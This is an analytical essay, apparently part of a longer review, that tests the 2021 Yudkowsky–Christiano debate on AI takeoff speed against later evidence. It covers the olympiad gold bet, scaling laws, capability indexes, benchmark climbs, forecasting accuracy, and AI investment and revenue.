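In the same post, he explained why the bet was weak evidence on the main dispute. Theorem proving had almost no past trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in it, so it could not test his claim that progress is continuous in crowded fields. It also had little economic value, so it could not test whether investors spend heavily on valuable AI before AGI. He thought the bet mostly tested one of his intuitions about a field he had never worked in.

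These two parts of the post fit together awkwardly. If the olympiad can't test continuity where it matters, a gold medal shouldn't move the odds of a hard takeoff by 20 points. Christiano's reason for the change was that a gold would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social facts than on gradual scaling. That makes most sense if a small, neglected field suddenly produces a winner, but the winners were general language models, the most heavily funded part of AI. This weakens the case for a large change, but it also means that Christiano's defenders can't dismiss the gold as a surprise from a neglected field.

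### Was the gold a jump?

*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (Epoch AI, 2025) argues that the 2025 result taught very little about what AI can do in mathematics. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. Chen rated the first five problems between 5 and 25, and problem 6 at 50. Since 2000, only one other olympiad had five problems that easy, and only two other problems had reached 50. AI had already solved harder problems than the first five. AlphaProof solved one rated 40 in 2024, and by May 2025 a Google model had solved one rated 30 from the US national olympiad. So the contest had no problems that were only slightly harder than those AI could already solve.

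The group does credit the models with greater reliability. Each had only one submission per problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap, although no program can check proofs written in ordinary language.

Its earlier forecasts show how much the choice of problems can matter. Before the contest, it gave a 70% chance that AlphaProof would win gold if DeepMind entered it, but only a 5% chance that a language model would solve problem 3 or 6 or find a really creative solution. Two language models then solved problem 3, which was unusually easy. More than 15% of the students solved it, the highest share for a problem 3 in over ten years.

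The best evidence for a jump is how fast language models learned to write proofs. In March 2025 none did well on the US national olympiad, and four months later two won gold at the international one. OpenAI's staff were surprised. Wei said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that when he joined the company he had thought a gold in 2025 "really unlikely." His colleague Noam Brown said Wei's small team had pursued a research idea that few people believed in. Yudkowsky had described breakthroughs of roughly this kind.

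But Google reached the same score at the same time, using what Brown described as a somewhat different approach, so the gold did not depend on one secret idea. Before any model succeeded, Epoch AI had written that existing models had much of the raw material for these proofs and needed only minor improvements. Google's public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved one of the 2025 problems when testers gave it several attempts, and earned much of the credit on two more. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported getting gold-level performance from the same model by organizing its attempts differently, without further training.

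Over three years, the best AI scores were 28, 35 and 42, or one more problem each year. The trend looks smooth, but it compares a specialized system that ran for days with general models that worked within the time limit, on papers of different difficulty. Wei described another smooth trend, in which top human performers take about 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes per problem on successive mathematics tests. He described it after the result, so it isn't evidence that anyone expected a gold in 2025.

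### Speed rather than smoothness

Forecasters mostly got the date wrong. According to figures that Mowshowitz reproduces, the median forecast for an AI gold was 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. The largest correction came three years before the event, so people had warning that AI mathematics was improving quickly, but even a year before the gold they expected it too late. This supports Yudkowsky's 2021 complaint that sceptics can't see reliably more than about two years ahead but rule things out over much longer periods.

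Christiano gave a similar explanation before he lost. He wrote that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He also thought he had overestimated the difficulty of a task he knew from being at the 2008 olympiad, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the question on which they differed most. The gold is evidence against Christiano's slow timelines. After the market resolved, one commenter on the bet said that people had conflated slow timelines with smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both.

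Someone who expected language models to keep improving fast, without any jump, could also have beaten both Yudkowsky's and Christiano's forecasts. In 2022 one commenter said that most deep learning researchers would put the chance of gold above Yudkowsky's 16%, and another reader posted an estimate of 30%. On a logarithmic score, the 30% estimate earned nearly one bit more than Yudkowsky's.

The verdict is *favours discontinuity*, because the event happened within the deadline and Yudkowsky had thought it twice as likely as Christiano had. Most of this one bit of evidence supports Yudkowsky's expectation of faster progress in mathematics rather than his expectation of a jump.

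## Did progress from larger training runs stay smooth?

Progress was smooth at first but later sped up. Through 2025, the error that language models make in predicting text fell steadily as developers trained larger models. Since early 2026 it has fallen much faster. Scores on tests of ability rose at a steady rate until 2024 and at a faster one afterwards, when developers began training models to reason. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky had predicted when such a change would happen or how large it would be.

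### Scaling laws

A language model first learns by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next word. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Perplexity expresses loss in plainer units. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words.

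In 2020, Jared Kaplan and other researchers working with OpenAI showed that loss falls along a predictable curve as developers increase computation, text and model size together. Each doubling of computation lowers loss by about the same small percentage. If that were 3%, for example, ten doublings, or about a thousand times the computation, would lower it by about 26%. Using these regularities, called scaling laws, a developer can train a few small models, extend the curve, and know roughly what loss a much larger model will reach before training it. Kaplan is now chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he still recommends loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

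### What a smooth curve was supposed to show

In his September 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that a model improves fairly smoothly, getting "better and more useful with each doubling." Whether a new kind of AI comes as a shock then depends on when somebody builds the first version. He thought the first version usually appears somewhat before that kind of AI would be a very big deal.

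Yudkowsky and Christiano debated Codex, then OpenAI's new model for writing code. Yudkowsky said it had "suddenly popped into existence" at a surprisingly high level, and he expected further jumps. Christiano agreed that it was a far better demonstration than any before it, but he thought it was still not useful and would improve gradually as the models grew.

Christiano's claim was strongest for crowded fields. That November, in the exchange where he and Yudkowsky argued about EfficientZero, he said that language modelling was not yet very competitive. He thought the field was a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than semiconductors. He said that anything close to transformative AI would have more work behind it than language models then had.

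Yudkowsky did not dispute the smooth curves, but he doubted that smooth inputs produce smooth gains in ability, or that smooth gains in ability have smooth effects on the world. He said many abilities seemed to appear at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and suggested the transformer as an example of a single insight that had unlocked text prediction. When Christiano asked whether they could at least agree that the speed of AI progress is measurable, Yudkowsky replied, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?"

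### GPT-3 and the Penn Treebank

In a 2021 comment on the debate, Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studies AI trends, measured progress by perplexity (lower is better) on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text long used to compare language models. GPT-3 scored 20.5, against 35.8 for GPT-2. Barnett judged that this put GPT-3 one or two years ahead of the trend in earlier results. That is a modest lead for a model more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2.

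Gwern, the writer who had estimated the gap for EfficientZero, replied that GPT-3's improvement on the Penn Treebank, from 36 equally likely words to 20, did not show that the model would be able to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. He thought GPT-3 mattered because it showed that scaling still worked after most of the field had dismissed it. He also argued that trends are not laws of physics, and that they continue only if somebody has found a new method by the time the current one runs out.

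Yudkowsky had a similar complaint. He said that perplexity figures would give a "pretty meaningless" idea of how far ahead of GPT-2 GPT-3 was.

Barnett and Gwern were mostly answering different questions. If Barnett's reading of the trend is right, GPT-3 does not contradict the claim that models improve smoothly with scale. But Christiano also expected people to see powerful AI coming. That requires warning about abilities, which a smooth loss curve had not provided.

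### An index of ability

Epoch AI has since built a better measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number per model. Epoch fits an S-shaped curve to each test, with a difficulty *b* and a steepness *a*, so that a model of ability *C* has an expected score of 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − b))). When *C* equals *b*, the expected score is 50%. If *a* is 0.2, the expected score rises from 12% at ten points below the difficulty to 88% at ten points above it, so a steady rise in ability can look like a leap on any single test.

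Fitting all the curves and abilities together makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they took. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. When the index was new, a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling in the length of task that AI could complete.

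The index shares the faults of its tests, which developers can train towards. The claim that ten points mean the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale also depends on the shape of the fitted curves. A high score doesn't guarantee useful work, either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

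In 2021, Christiano had suggested a different measure: how fast the computation needed for a fixed level of performance falls. Yudkowsky thought it would be "cool to measure" but not obviously relevant to anything important. Epoch AI used the index to estimate it and found that the training computation needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year. A developer's models would therefore improve even if its training budget never grew, and larger runs explain only part of the progress since 2020.

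### GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models

GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and the best models of the next year barely beat it. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out in February 2025, scored 138. Many commentators took its modest gains as a sign that returns to scale were slowing.

Epoch AI's figures don't show a slowdown. GPT-4.5 scored about two points above Epoch's trend line for leading models of its type, which stood at 135.6 on the day of release. That put it about four months ahead of trend. GPT-4.5 also had a lower loss than GPT-4o, about 0.876 compared with about 0.904, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's comparison.

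GPT-4.5 disappointed people because OpenAI had already released something better. In September 2024 the company introduced o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers train them with much more reinforcement learning, a second stage in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The full o1 scored 143 in December, five points higher than GPT-4.5 scored two months later.

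Loss doesn't reflect these gains because it measures only the first stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o scored 127 and the reasoning model o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of the index, although their pretraining losses were roughly equal. Three successive Claude Sonnet models went from 130 to 133 to 140 with nearly the same loss. Gwern's objection to the Penn Treebank therefore applies even more strongly to reasoning models, since anyone watching only loss would have seen little or no improvement.

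### How much the slope changed

Epoch AI first estimated that progress sped up in April 2024, with the best score rising about 8 points a year before then and about 15 a year afterwards. Its more careful follow-up, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data on four measures of ability and checked how well each predicted the later data. On three measures the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

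The evidence has two weaknesses. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit almost as well as the pair of lines, so the data can't firmly distinguish a sudden bend from a gradual one. The three measures also rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth measure, built from machine-learning puzzles that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

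In September 2026, with more data, Epoch AI estimated that scores rose 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. The table below extends the slower trend past February 2025, where Epoch AI's own fit ends, and converts each model's lead over that trend into years of progress at the slower rate.

| Model | Released | Index | Old trend on that date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
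| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 129 | 130 | −0.3 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 | 133 | 0.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 134 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 138 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 | 143 | 2.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | 146 | 4.3 |

Claude Fable 5.2 holds the latest record. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it ahead of the previous best, GPT-6 Astra's 169, and above the trend for reasoning models, but caution that it is one data point. It is about six points above that trend, near the top of the 90% range Epoch AI had projected for a new record at that date.

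Scores at the top of the index are less certain than they look. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had given Astra 166, but scores can change because Epoch refits the whole index as results come in. Epoch also changed its statistical method in November, and Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects to how the new version treats perfect scores. An S-shaped curve never reaches 100%, so Epoch has to choose a value to replace perfect scores. That choice affects the strongest models most because they have the most perfect scores.

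### Trend break or more investment?

No single release in the table is far ahead of the one before. The first reasoning models were about seven months ahead of the old trend, and the lead has since grown by about 1.7 years every year. The trend break is small if it has to happen at one moment, but large if it can build up over two years, because that adds up to four years of extra progress.

A continuity proponent can attribute the steeper line to increased spending, as Christiano did for Go. Developers had spent little on reinforcement learning for language models, so they could increase that spending very quickly once it worked. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst argues that the speed-up may be temporary because the laboratories are scaling up costlier methods from a very low base. He adds that the speed-up began at least 18 months before coding tools could have helped researchers,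 so AI speeding up its own development can't be the original cause. On his account, the line should flatten once the new methods become as expensive as the old ones, but it had not flattened by November 2026.

This explanation weakens Christiano's case. He had argued that by the time AGI is near, a crowded industry will have used up cheap gains of the kind DeepMind found in Go. By 2024 language models were the most heavily funded part of AI, yet a large, cheap gain was still available. Christiano can repeat his 2021 point that the field was far less crowded than it will be near AGI, but he never said how crowded a field must be before such gains disappear.

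### Loss in 2026

Loss began falling much faster in 2026. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published loss figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's own codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two trend lines to these figures. The logarithm of perplexity, a measure of loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

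Larger training runs may not be the main reason for recent progress. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and often far fewer. He said that people tend to overestimate the figure. Few developers publish such numbers, so outsiders don't know how large the largest runs of 2026 were.

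The acceleration does not refute the scaling laws, which relate loss to computation, not time. Better data, better algorithms and faster growth in computation would all make loss fall faster without changing how much each doubling of computation reduces it. OpenAI's figures may also make the recent models look better than they are. The test consists of code, so a developer that trained on a larger share of code would score better without predicting other text any better. oaoage reports Kaplan's warning that developers can shift their loss figures by changing how they train or how they format the test. Anthropic, which uses a different test, also recorded a sharp drop in loss for an unreleased model in November 2026, so the change is probably not just a quirk of OpenAI's data.

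### What each side can claim

Continuity proponents can point out that the reasoning models improved in modest steps, and that the first of them were weak enough to leave time for better ones. The new method came from the best-funded laboratories, not from a neglected part of the field, and others soon adopted it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model that scored 140 in January 2025, four months after o1-preview scored 136. Christiano also expected growth to accelerate in his 2018 essay, so a steeper trend does not by itself contradict his view.

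Discontinuity proponents can argue that a change of method mattered more than two years of scaling, and that the scaling curves did not predict it. That fits Yudkowsky's claim that smooth inputs need not produce smooth abilities, and Gwern's claim that a trend lasts only until somebody has to find the next method. But Yudkowsky had not given odds on a break in general ability by any date, or singled out reasoning as where one would occur.

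This evidence *does not separate the two*. Both men expected loss to keep falling smoothly, and it did for about four years after their debate. Neither had said beforehand how likely a bend like the one in 2024 was.

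## Did test scores climb gradually through the human range?

On most tests with a clear human range, scores climbed gradually. AI took two to five years to go from the level of ordinary or strong amateur performers to that of the best, or nearly the best, at Go, exam questions, competition mathematics and programming contests. Scores on some newer tests rose from almost nothing to near-perfect in about a year or less. The gradual climbs fit Christiano's forecast, but Yudkowsky never said how long the climb would take.

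### What each side expected

In their 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the question only briefly. Christiano said AI would probably "move slowly through the human range on many tasks," and that Yudkowsky's view seemed to imply it would go quickly from much worse than people to much better. Christiano wasn't sure they could turn this into a bet. Yudkowsky asked for his ten-year predictions. Christiano said AI would become gradually more useful in each field until its output was comparable to people's, and he expected its impact to then double in about a year rather than weeks.

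Yudkowsky had argued since 2008 that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees. An AI improving at a constant speed along that scale would spend a long time below the human range and then cross it very quickly. But his argument is about general intelligence, and he did not use it to forecast scores on particular tests.

One commenter on the transcript gave a median guess that ability would rise nonlinearly with a 100-fold increase in model size in at least two cases in 2022 and at least 100 by 2030. The commenter expected such cases to be happening constantly by the time of any explosive takeoff, and thought one unusually large case might set off the rest. The commenter wasn't sure which side this supported, but guessed that it was closer to Christiano's.

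### Timing the climb

The human range is the span between a weak human performer and the best one. The simplest test is to count the months between AI matching the weak performer and matching the best, though the result depends on who counts as weak.

MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American school competitions, has unusually good human reference points. When Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues published it in March 2021, they gave 20 of the problems to university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 40%, two who liked it got 70% and 75%, and a three-time olympiad gold medalist got 90%. The best language model scored about 7%.

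In June 2022, Google's Minerva scored 50%, passing the weakest student. OpenAI reached 78% in May 2023, above the students who liked mathematics, and its reasoning model o1 reached about 95% in September 2024, above the medalist. OpenAI measured both of its scores on a sample of 500 problems. AI therefore entered the human range in one jump and then took 27 months to climb through it.

Google built Minerva from PaLM, a general model that scored 9% on MATH. Further training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages raised the score to 34%. Having the model answer each problem many times and taking the most common answer raised it to 50%. Few people had tried these steps on MATH before, so Christiano could attribute the jump to a sudden increase in effort, as he had with the one in Go.

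The table gives the same calculation for other contests and tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from law to physics.

| Contest or test | Lower mark | Upper mark | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Weak club player, 1967 | World champion, 1997 | 30 years |
| Go | Strong amateur, 2012 | World number one, May 2017 | About 5 years |
| MMLU | Untrained online workers (35%), by September 2020 | Estimated expert level (90%), December 2023 | At least 39 months |
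| Programming contests | Typical entrant, February 2022 | Second place in an elite final, July 2025 | 41 months |
| MATH | Student who disliked mathematics, June 2022 | Olympiad medalist, September 2024 | 27 months |

None of these climbs took weeks, although the last part could be quick. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a professional of modest rank, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, five months later. The times get shorter down the table, roughly as Yudkowsky had imagined when he spoke of AI going from human to superhuman faster on each successive task. The times are only loosely comparable, because the lower mark is a strong player in Go but a reluctant student in MATH. The chess and Go results also predate the debate, so neither man can get credit for predicting them.

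### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has about 50 research-level problems. Most mathematicians could probably solve only the few near their own specialty, so Tier 4 has no clear human range. It is still the best recent test of whether scores rise gradually or suddenly.

Percentages are a poor guide to whether scores climbed gradually, because a score near 0% or 100% has little room to move. Odds are a better measure. A model that solves 5% of problems solves one for every 19 it misses, and a model that solves 88% solves about seven for every one it misses.

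| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Solved to missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best at launch | 5% | 1 to 19 |
| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 1 to 7 |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 3 to 5 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 7 to 1 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 41 to 1 |

The odds rose by factors of roughly 3, 4, 12 and 6. The test changed between the two scores behind the factor of 12, so that apparent jump may partly reflect the change. According to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an audit found errors in 42% of the original problems, and Epoch AI released a corrected set in June that raised scores across the board. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* had already recorded two faulty Tier 4 problems in January, one because of a fault in the grading program.

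As a rough calculation, suppose that 42% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty and that no model could get credit for those. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would then have been about 65% of the remaining problems, and the four factors would become about 3, 6, 4 and 6, so the largest step would no longer stand out. The true correction was probably smaller, since some faulty problems may have had usable answers.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI used in the original Tier 4, but the results don't suggest that this gave its models an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved at least once were also hidden from OpenAI.

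GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. It solved six in each run, but not the same six, so its score was 13% for a single run and 17% if problems solved in either run counted. A difference of that size can look like months of progress when a developer reports its best effort and an independent tester reports a single run.

The quickest climb through the human range was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, which people learn by playing. When the test came out in March 2026, people could finish every game and the best models scored below 1%. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9% for the model. That is far faster than any climb in the first table, but the scoring magnifies the change. It divides the number of moves a person needs by the number the AI needs, then squares the result, so an AI that takes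 ten times as many moves as a person gets only 1%. Going from 1% to 100% therefore takes only a tenfold gain in efficiency, though that is still a large gain for six months.

### Emergent abilities

How to judge the forecast of 100 nonlinear cases also depends on scoring. In January 2022, soon after that forecast, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* that larger scale would bring new kinds of behavior. He had only four historical examples from machine learning, and in an *Appendix* he admitted that it was hard to tell whether they were the start of a trend or cherry-picked. He relied about as much on how common such changes are in other sciences, especially biology.

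*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (February 2022) described how a model's overall error falls predictably with scale, while its specific abilities appear unpredictably. Other researchers defined an ability as emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of two-digit multiplication, which GPT-3 could do without specific training, but only above a certain size. CeSIA, a French AI safety center, describes a 2022 case in which an image generator learned to spell words correctly somewhere between 3 billion and 20 billion parameters.

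In November 2022 Jason Wei, then at Google, published a list of 137 emergent abilities. Taken at face value, the list already met the forecast for 2030.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a ten-symbol answer earns credit only if every symbol is right. If the model gets each symbol right with probability *p*, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

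| Accuracy per symbol | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column improves steadily, while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 language tasks, appeared under just two all-or-nothing measures. The curves it checked became smooth when the same models' answers received partial credit.

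If the same share held for Wei's list, only about 11 of his 137 cases would fall outside those two measures. That would still satisfy the forecast of two cases in 2022 but fall far short of the forecast of 100 by 2030. Nobody had specified beforehand which count to use.

The choice of tasks could also have inflated the number of jumps. In comments on the 2021 transcript, one reader pointed to early BIG-bench results in which the average score rose slowly up to about 10 billion parameters and much faster after that. Another replied that contributors had probably submitted tasks that small models failed. Each task's score follows an S-shaped curve, so scores on tasks chosen to be just out of reach will accelerate together as models grow.

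A third commenter noted that developers increase model size in big steps, so a single step can move performance halfway up a smooth curve, as happened with GPT-3 and arithmetic. People who see only the released models would get little warning, even if a full set of intermediate sizes would have shown a gradual rise.

Later experiments found that some of the jumps are not caused only by how tests are scored. Researchers trained the same small model many times from different random starting points. On some tasks, near a threshold size, each copy either learned the skill or failed to, with few results in between, and the split remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy. The average across copies can then rise smoothly with size while a developer who trains only one copy sees a jump. It is less clear whether this carries over to very large models. Steinhardt thought, in a reply collected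 in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, that it might be hard for a single factor to dominate a large, complex system, which would make changes smoother, but that it could go either way.

A model can make a real jump on a single task without a jump in general ability. Most useful work draws on many skills, so when a model suddenly masters one, another becomes the limit. The Epoch Capabilities Index has moved in smaller steps than some of the tests it combines.

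### How the forecasters did

Forecasters have repeatedly expected test scores to rise more slowly than they did. In August 2021 Steinhardt paid the forecasting company Hypermind to collect predictions on several tests. Its forecasters expected the best score on MATH to be about 13% in June 2022, but it was 50%, a level they had not expected until 2025. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the best model scored 67.5%. Progress was slower than they expected on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate tampering.

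The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a larger tournament in the summer of 2022 and reviewed it in 2025. It compared superforecasters, people with excellent records on general questions, with specialists in each subject. On MATH, MMLU, a reading-comprehension test and the olympiad gold medal, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the specialists 24.6%. Based on the ratio of these averages, the specialists scored about 1.3 bits higher on a typical question, but both groups had expected much less progress.

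A more recent forecast was also too low. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a prediction market about the end of 2026, put most of the probability between 60% and 80% and only 4% on a score of 90% or more. GPT-6 Astra passed 90% in September. The traders may have been unlucky as well as cautious, because the market's rules allowed a corrected test to decide the outcome, and the traders may not have known how many of the original problems were faulty.

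Steinhardt concluded from the early misses that people should expect human-level AI sooner than they had, and should rely more on general rates of technological progress than on their own detailed models, which kept turning out wrong. Eli Lifland, another forecaster, warned against changing too much on a few results, citing an earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus that found weak evidence that its users expected more progress than happened. He still moved his own estimate for advanced AI earlier, to around 2050, partly because of the MATH results.

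As with the olympiad, these are mainly errors about pace, since a score can rise twice as fast as expected and still rise smoothly. Minerva's result on MATH does look like a trend break on the surface. FrontierMath scores mostly don't, since the odds rose by a substantial factor every few months. Simply extending the early trend in those odds would have given scores above 50% by mid-2026, without predicting a jump.

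Disputes over which results count can also affect the size of a forecast's miss. Steinhardt once asked why certain results on MATH should not count towards a Metaculus question, since nothing in its text ruled them out. Hendrycks replied that he had specified at the start that models could not use calculators. He said a model with a calculator can solve many competition problems by trying a thousand possibilities, which tests whether it can write a short program rather than solve the problem. The human scores on MATH also came from people working by hand.

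### Saturated tests

A test stops measuring progress once models get nearly everything right. MATH and MMLU reached that point by 2024, and OpenAI now describes Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 as saturated. Researchers then write a harder test, usually by choosing problems that current models fail, so scores on it start near zero. A history of these scores will look like a series of leaps even if the underlying ability rises at a constant rate.

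A test's mix of difficulties can also make steady progress look sudden. Epoch AI pointed out that the 2025 olympiad had a gap in difficulty just above what AI could already solve. Models improving steadily through such a gap would all get the same score, then appear to leap once they could solve the harder problems.

Christiano's forecast that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks has held up reasonably well, particularly for results before 2025. This is little evidence for his view over Yudkowsky's, because the opposite forecast was Christiano's reading of Yudkowsky's view, and Yudkowsky did not adopt that forecast or put a number on it. A third person counted the nonlinear cases, and the result depends on the scoring. The verdict is *does not separate the two*.

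## Did investment and revenue grow as the continuity side expected?

Investment and revenue mostly grew as the continuity side expected, though revenue grew faster than Christiano expected. The largest technology companies now invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mainly in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $130 billion a year, and their combined revenue has risen steeply but fairly evenly. Christiano's forecast for coding assistants was at least eight times too low, and coding is one of the fields where Yudkowsky had said he would bet on a jump.

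### What each man expected

In his 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano said he thought heavy spending near AGI would rule out a leap like the one DeepMind made in Go. He estimated annual spending at about $10 billion on AI research and about $100 billion on hardware research, and said he was betting on "something more like trillions" by the time AGI was close.

He expected most of this to come from investors hoping for future profit, though he thought revenue would probably be in the trillions by then. When he talked about things getting crazy, he meant that Google would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, chipmaking would expand massively, and speculators would push up the value of AI companies until a significant share of world output went into AI research.

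Yudkowsky said this all sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He thought investment could grow that quickly only if AI made huge profits that regulators couldn't stop. As an example, he said nobody could profit from a 10% better version of e-gold, an early digital currency, because e-gold was already illegal. Someone had to invent Bitcoin, which held off regulators long enough to grow to a trillion dollars. He asked where in such an economy a general AI revolution could happen. Christiano listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines, and thought it improbable that every country would refuse to build them. He also thought AI companies could fairly easily reach a few hundred billion dollars a year in revenue, because technology companies could redirect their existing research and development spending.

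A little over an hour after saying "prohibited," Yudkowsky weakened the claim by suggesting that the decisive system might be an odd prototype outside the main work of a trillion-dollar field. The next day he gave an example in which somebody spends $1 billion on computing for the key path to AGI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. Heavy investment alone therefore can't refute his view, and it counts against him only to the extent that he had thought it unlikely.

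### Spending and valuations

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, build most of the large data centers that run AI. According to their accounts, together they spent roughly $130 billion on buildings and equipment in 2021, when much of the money went into Amazon's warehouses. They spent about $230 billion in 2024 and about $400 billion in 2025, and at the start of 2026 they planned to spend around $650 billion that year. The 2026 plan equals about half of one percent of world output, well short of what Christiano imagined for the last years before AGI, though he did not say when those years would come.

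Private investors have also put in large sums. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May 2026 that Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, had raised $65 billion in a single round that valued it at $965 billion. OpenAI's most recent valuation at that point was $852 billion. The $65 billion was more than six times what Christiano thought the world was spending on AI research each year in 2021. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, expected Anthropic to be worth $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion when its shares began trading, and to raise another $100 billion from the sale.

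In 2021 Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano expected AI companies to be worth more than Tesla or Bitcoin, and pointed out that both had soared without much effect on housing or steel production. Christiano didn't expect steel production to rise either, and thought it might even fall as manufacturers shifted capacity to computers. The valuations are what Christiano predicted, but both men had said that valuations can soar without changing most of the economy.

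Christiano also described a pattern of spending that would make his view "more like" Yudkowsky's. Research and development spending would jump from a total of $100 billion over all previous years to $1 trillion in a single year.

Nobody publishes a total for AI research spending, but a generous substitute is everything the four companies have spent on buildings and equipment since the start of 2021. That total took about four years to grow from $130 billion to $1 trillion, and their annual spending didn't double in any of those years. Anthropic has made the most dramatic single commitment, agreeing to buy or lease $900.9 billion of computing capacity and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Only about half, $451.6 billion, falls due by the end of 2030. No leap of the kind Christiano described has happened,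 but this supports him only weakly because Yudkowsky had not forecast one.

### Revenue

Annualized revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year. In the table below, OpenAI supplied its own figures up to 2025, and The Wall Street Journal reported the latest one. The Anthropic figures come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* and, for 2026, from EconoTimes.

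| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together | Growth since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $2 billion | $0.09 billion | $2.1 billion | |
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | $1 billion | $7 billion | 3.4 times |
| End of 2025 | $20 billion | $9 billion | $29 billion | 4.1 times |
| October–November 2026 | $50 billion | $81 billion | $131 billion | 4.5 times |

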